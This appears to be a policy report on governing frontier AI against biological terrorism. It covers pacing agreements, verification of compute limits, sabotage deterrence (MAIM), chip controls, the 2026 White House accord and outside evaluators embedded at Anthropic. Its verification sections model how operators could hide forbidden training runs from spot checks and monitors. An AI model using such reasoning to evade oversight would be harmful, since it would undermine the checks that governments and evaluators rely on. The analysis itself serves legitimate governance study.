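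Of the measures in the pacing proposals, this redirection would help most directly against biological attacks, because some of the computing power could go to vaccine design or disease detection. Slowing research could also delay a model able to guide a novice through laboratory work, but the effect on terrorism depends on who slows down. Suppose a leading company would develop such a model in 12 months, and an open-weight equivalent would follow eight months later. The Institute estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by eight months. Epoch estimated half that lag for open models.

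| | Leading company's model | Open-weight equivalent | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 20 | 8 months |
| Only the leading company slows down | Month 18 | Month 20 | 2 months |
| Open-weight developers are delayed equally | Month 18 | Month 26 | 8 months |

If only the leading company slows down, terrorists get the open-weight model on the same date as before, and governments have six fewer months to study the danger in a model that its developer can still restrict. If the open-weight developers are also delayed, perhaps because they distill the leading company's models, governments keep the full eight months and gain another six before anyone has the ability.

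Amodei wants to stop large-scale distillation, and doing so would slow some developers of open-weight models. But Anthropic says it has never advocated banning such models, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A pacing agreement that left those developers free to continue could therefore shorten the warning time for a biological attack.

### The temptation to cheat

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. The same logic applies to countries.

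Verification can change the calculation. Let d be the chance that others detect a cheat, G what the cheat gains if nobody notices, and L what it loses if somebody does. Cheating pays if:

(1 − d)G > dL

If the gain from secretly continuing equals the loss from the penalty, inspectors need to catch cheats more than half the time. If the gain is four times the loss, they need to catch more than 80%. Anthropic thinks the temptation would be enormous, because whoever continued while others stopped could take the lead. It also said in a June report that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the report in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

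Within one country, the threat of legal action might be enough. The Institute for Progress thinks the United States could enforce limits on its own companies without new technology, though this might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. An international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or closed data centres. The Institute describes four kinds of technology that might make narrower limits possible:

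- Meters attached to a data centre's equipment would record signals such as power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips were doing.
- Secure features built into the chips would support particular claims about their use.
- Spot checks would repeat a small sample of the computing work to see whether it matched what the operator had reported.
- A trusted AI system would inspect confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

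Spot checks can work with surprisingly small samples. If inspectors repeat a share s of all jobs, chosen at random, and the operator has disguised n forbidden jobs among them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

With a 1% sample, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who ran 300 forbidden jobs, but only a 1% chance of catching one who ran a single large job. The method also works only at data centres that operators have declared. Intelligence agencies would have to find undeclared ones, using satellite images, informants and records of chip sales.

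None of these technologies is mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on them worldwide, and most of the promising ideas have no working prototype. The Institute wants CAISI and the AI industry to lead a consortium that would build test equipment and eventually a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team cheated. This would provide much better evidence than a demonstration by the inventors.

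Verification could also be used directly in biology. The Institute suggests that companies might prove to one another, without revealing their other data, that they had not trained their models on certain virology research. A company that left the data out would then know that its competitors had done the same. Biological design tools are a harder problem, because developing them takes so little computing power that a system monitoring the largest data centres could easily miss them.

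### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that voluntary pauses can stop a race between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before moving to Meta. They think a state would endanger everyone if it lost control of a very powerful AI, and could dominate its rivals if it kept control. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds.

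Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might secretly degrade a rival's training runs, attack its computers or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Since every state would know this, none would risk an outright bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is so easy that this standoff already exists, and that governments can only choose whether to manage it.

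Deterrence of this kind requires each side to recognise a dangerous project in time. Automated research is harder to detect than a missile test, which is visible from space, because it happens in software, in data centres that also do ordinary work. Even OpenAI's chief scientist finds it increasingly hard to tell how capable his company's models are, so a foreign intelligence service could hardly be confident in its assessment. Its government might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that posed no special danger.

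An attack could also lead to a wider war. A government whose data centre failed might not know whether the cause was a fault, a limited warning or the start of a larger attack, and it might have nuclear weapons. The paper's precedents also raise some doubt about deterrence. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

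To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let one another see some of what happens inside the centres. This transparency could reduce the detection problem, but it needs much the same immature technology as pacing. The paper itself lists surveilling rival projects and defining escalation thresholds among its "wicked problems", which have no clear-cut solution. The best argument for the strategy is that states are tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it.

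Threats of this kind do not deter a terrorist group, because it has no data centre to lose. Against terrorism, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, which they think is in every state's interest. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, protect the trained parameters of powerful models from theft, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious users. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this last measure to screening DNA orders.

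These controls would help with future models, but they fit poorly with threats of sabotage. A shared register of advanced chips would help keep the chips away from terrorists, but a rival could also use it to find buildings to attack. Spies who broke into a company to spoil a training run could also copy the model, and a terrorist group would want to buy or steal that copy.

### Chip controls and the length of a lead

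Supporters of a national lead want the United States to stay far enough ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones and that their models are about eight months ahead. It attributes much of this advantage to export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

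The United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but gaps in the controls let China reduce that advantage. It buys some American chips legally, smuggles others, has foreign factories make chips through intermediaries, and rents computers abroad. The White House asserts that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on American chips in Thailand. The November 2026 restrictions were aimed at the rentals abroad.

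The Institute thinks that with tighter controls and less distillation, the lead could exceed two years in the best case. American companies could then move computing power from automated research to safety without falling behind. Amodei also combines pacing with chip controls and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

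Greater efficiency erodes any such lead. If developers need g times less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, a developer with A times less computing power than the leader can match the leader's current model after t years, where:

t = log A ÷ log g

The Institute puts g at ten or more, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match today's best model in about a year, and one with a thousandth would in about three years. Chinese developers lag by less than a year, probably in part because of distillation. A terrorist group would need longer than the formula suggests, because the formula doesn't account for the skill and data that training requires, but such a group would rarely train a model if it could download one.

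Chip controls delay the spread of a dangerous ability but do not prevent it. Protecting model parameters does more against terrorism, because a thief who copies them gets the ability immediately, without the company's filters. The Institute says companies currently cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing parameters, and it recommends a highly secure government data centre as a prototype. RAND estimates that a small one would cost $37 million to $50 million.

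One measure in this plan could help companies share warnings. The Institute wants Congress to protect AI companies from competition lawsuits when they share intelligence about threats, mainly to help them act together against distillation. A pending bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would offer this protection only as a defence a company could raise after being sued. If Congress strengthened the bill and made clear that it covered biological misuse, lawyers would have less reason to stop one company from asking another about a suspicious user.

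### The June 2026 cut-off of foreign users

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Goldstein, the department cited national security but did not say what the danger was. The government later reversed the order.

An order against all foreign nationals treats a British virologist the same as a hostile intelligence service. It can also apply to foreign scientists working in American universities and companies, some of whom would be best qualified to judge a model's biological abilities. The order meant that the American government could cut off UK AISI's access to a model without warning. Washington's September request to withhold new models from British testers raised the same problem three months later.

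Britain has much to lose from another such order, because its AI Biosecurity Lab will rely partly on access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the US government cut off foreign users during an outbreak, the lab could lose the tools it was using to find a treatment. Allies can reduce this risk by keeping older models on their own computers or by paying for alternatives, including open-weight models. But paying for open-weight models would increase demand for systems that nobody can recall once they are released.

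A short cut-off can still be justified if testers find that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, because suspending access is quicker than repairing the safeguards. But the suspension should also cover American users, since the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case was an American. Allied testers should keep their access so that they can check the finding.

### The White House accord

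On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single-page document. Each company should:

- monitor its models in training and use, in areas that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
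- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So two companies could each claim to have checked their models' biological abilities, one with a long laboratory trial and the other with a written quiz.

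CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold their first board committee meetings. None of the reported deadlines is specific to biology. An administration taskforce is also due to report in early February on AI's risks and opportunities.

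The accord could still help in a biological case, because each company will have a named team responsible for its safeguards. Of the five companies whose tools Boko Haram used, only DeepSeek has not signed. The accord does not cover the university laboratories that publish many biological design tools, and it contains nothing to help a company decide whether to report a particular user to the FBI.

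### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has advanced furthest. He compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could check that a company was keeping its promises while it was still training a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit independent evaluators.

By 15 October, six employees of METR had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text. Before this arrangement, both Anthropic and OpenAI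 had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

SecureBio, the evaluator that specialises in biology, has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, while other evaluators can see most of the company's internal work. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

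The ban on customer data protects users' privacy, but it also prevents METR's staff from looking for a plotter or checking whether Anthropic overlooked one. They could instead test the procedure with invented accounts, as in a drill. Their independence is also limited, because Anthropic chose them and can end the arrangement. A government licence for evaluators, or a rule that companies must give public reasons for dismissing one, would make their approval more convincing to an ally and perhaps to a rival.

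Critics of pacing doubt that good practice inside one company will spread far enough. Amodei expects companies to copy one another's safeguards to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's effort to lead also pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI sooner. Both effects are plausible. To reduce biological risk, the copying would have to reach the developers with the weakest safeguards, who are the least likely to compete for the same staff.

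### Rivalry and the willingness to warn

Officials in Beijing may treat a biological warning differently depending on which plan they think Washington is following. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei openly combines pacing with chip controls.

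Suppose a Chinese AI company finds a user who seems to be planning an attack in the United States. To warn American officials credibly, the company might have to reveal how its model works, where the model runs and what the user could get from it. The officials could then learn that the company was renting restricted chips or had distilled an American model, and they might respond with new sanctions. A company that expected this would have good reason not to report the user.

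Plans for a national lead could discourage contact in another way. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to concentrate on Chinese regulators and AI executives while American diplomats discuss shared safety guidelines with China. Governments often spy on the people they negotiate with, and Chinese officials doubtless expect it. But a regulator who might be a target will be careful about calling an American counterpart with an uncertain suspicion, and early warnings of a biological plot would usually be uncertain.

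Other parts of the same plans could make cooperation easier. Chinese and American companies both signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the Institute proposes building on these with common guidelines for automated research. A guideline on whom companies should contact about a suspected biological attack would not require either country to slow down. Work on verification could eventually let a company prove, without handing over its secrets, that it had withheld dangerous data from a model. The current US-China dialogue includes no verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, 2026).

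Plans that rely on threats of sabotage, such as MAIM, are the hardest to combine with warnings about safety flaws. If Chinese engineers found a flaw in an American company's biological safeguards, reporting it would reveal that they had been probing the company's systems. Under MAIM, American officials might see that probing as preparation for an attack. The two governments could agree in advance on a way to report such flaws, and promise not to use the reports as grounds for sanctions or chip controls. The promise would be easy to make, but a company would probably want to see the governments keep it in a minor case before relying on it in a serious one.
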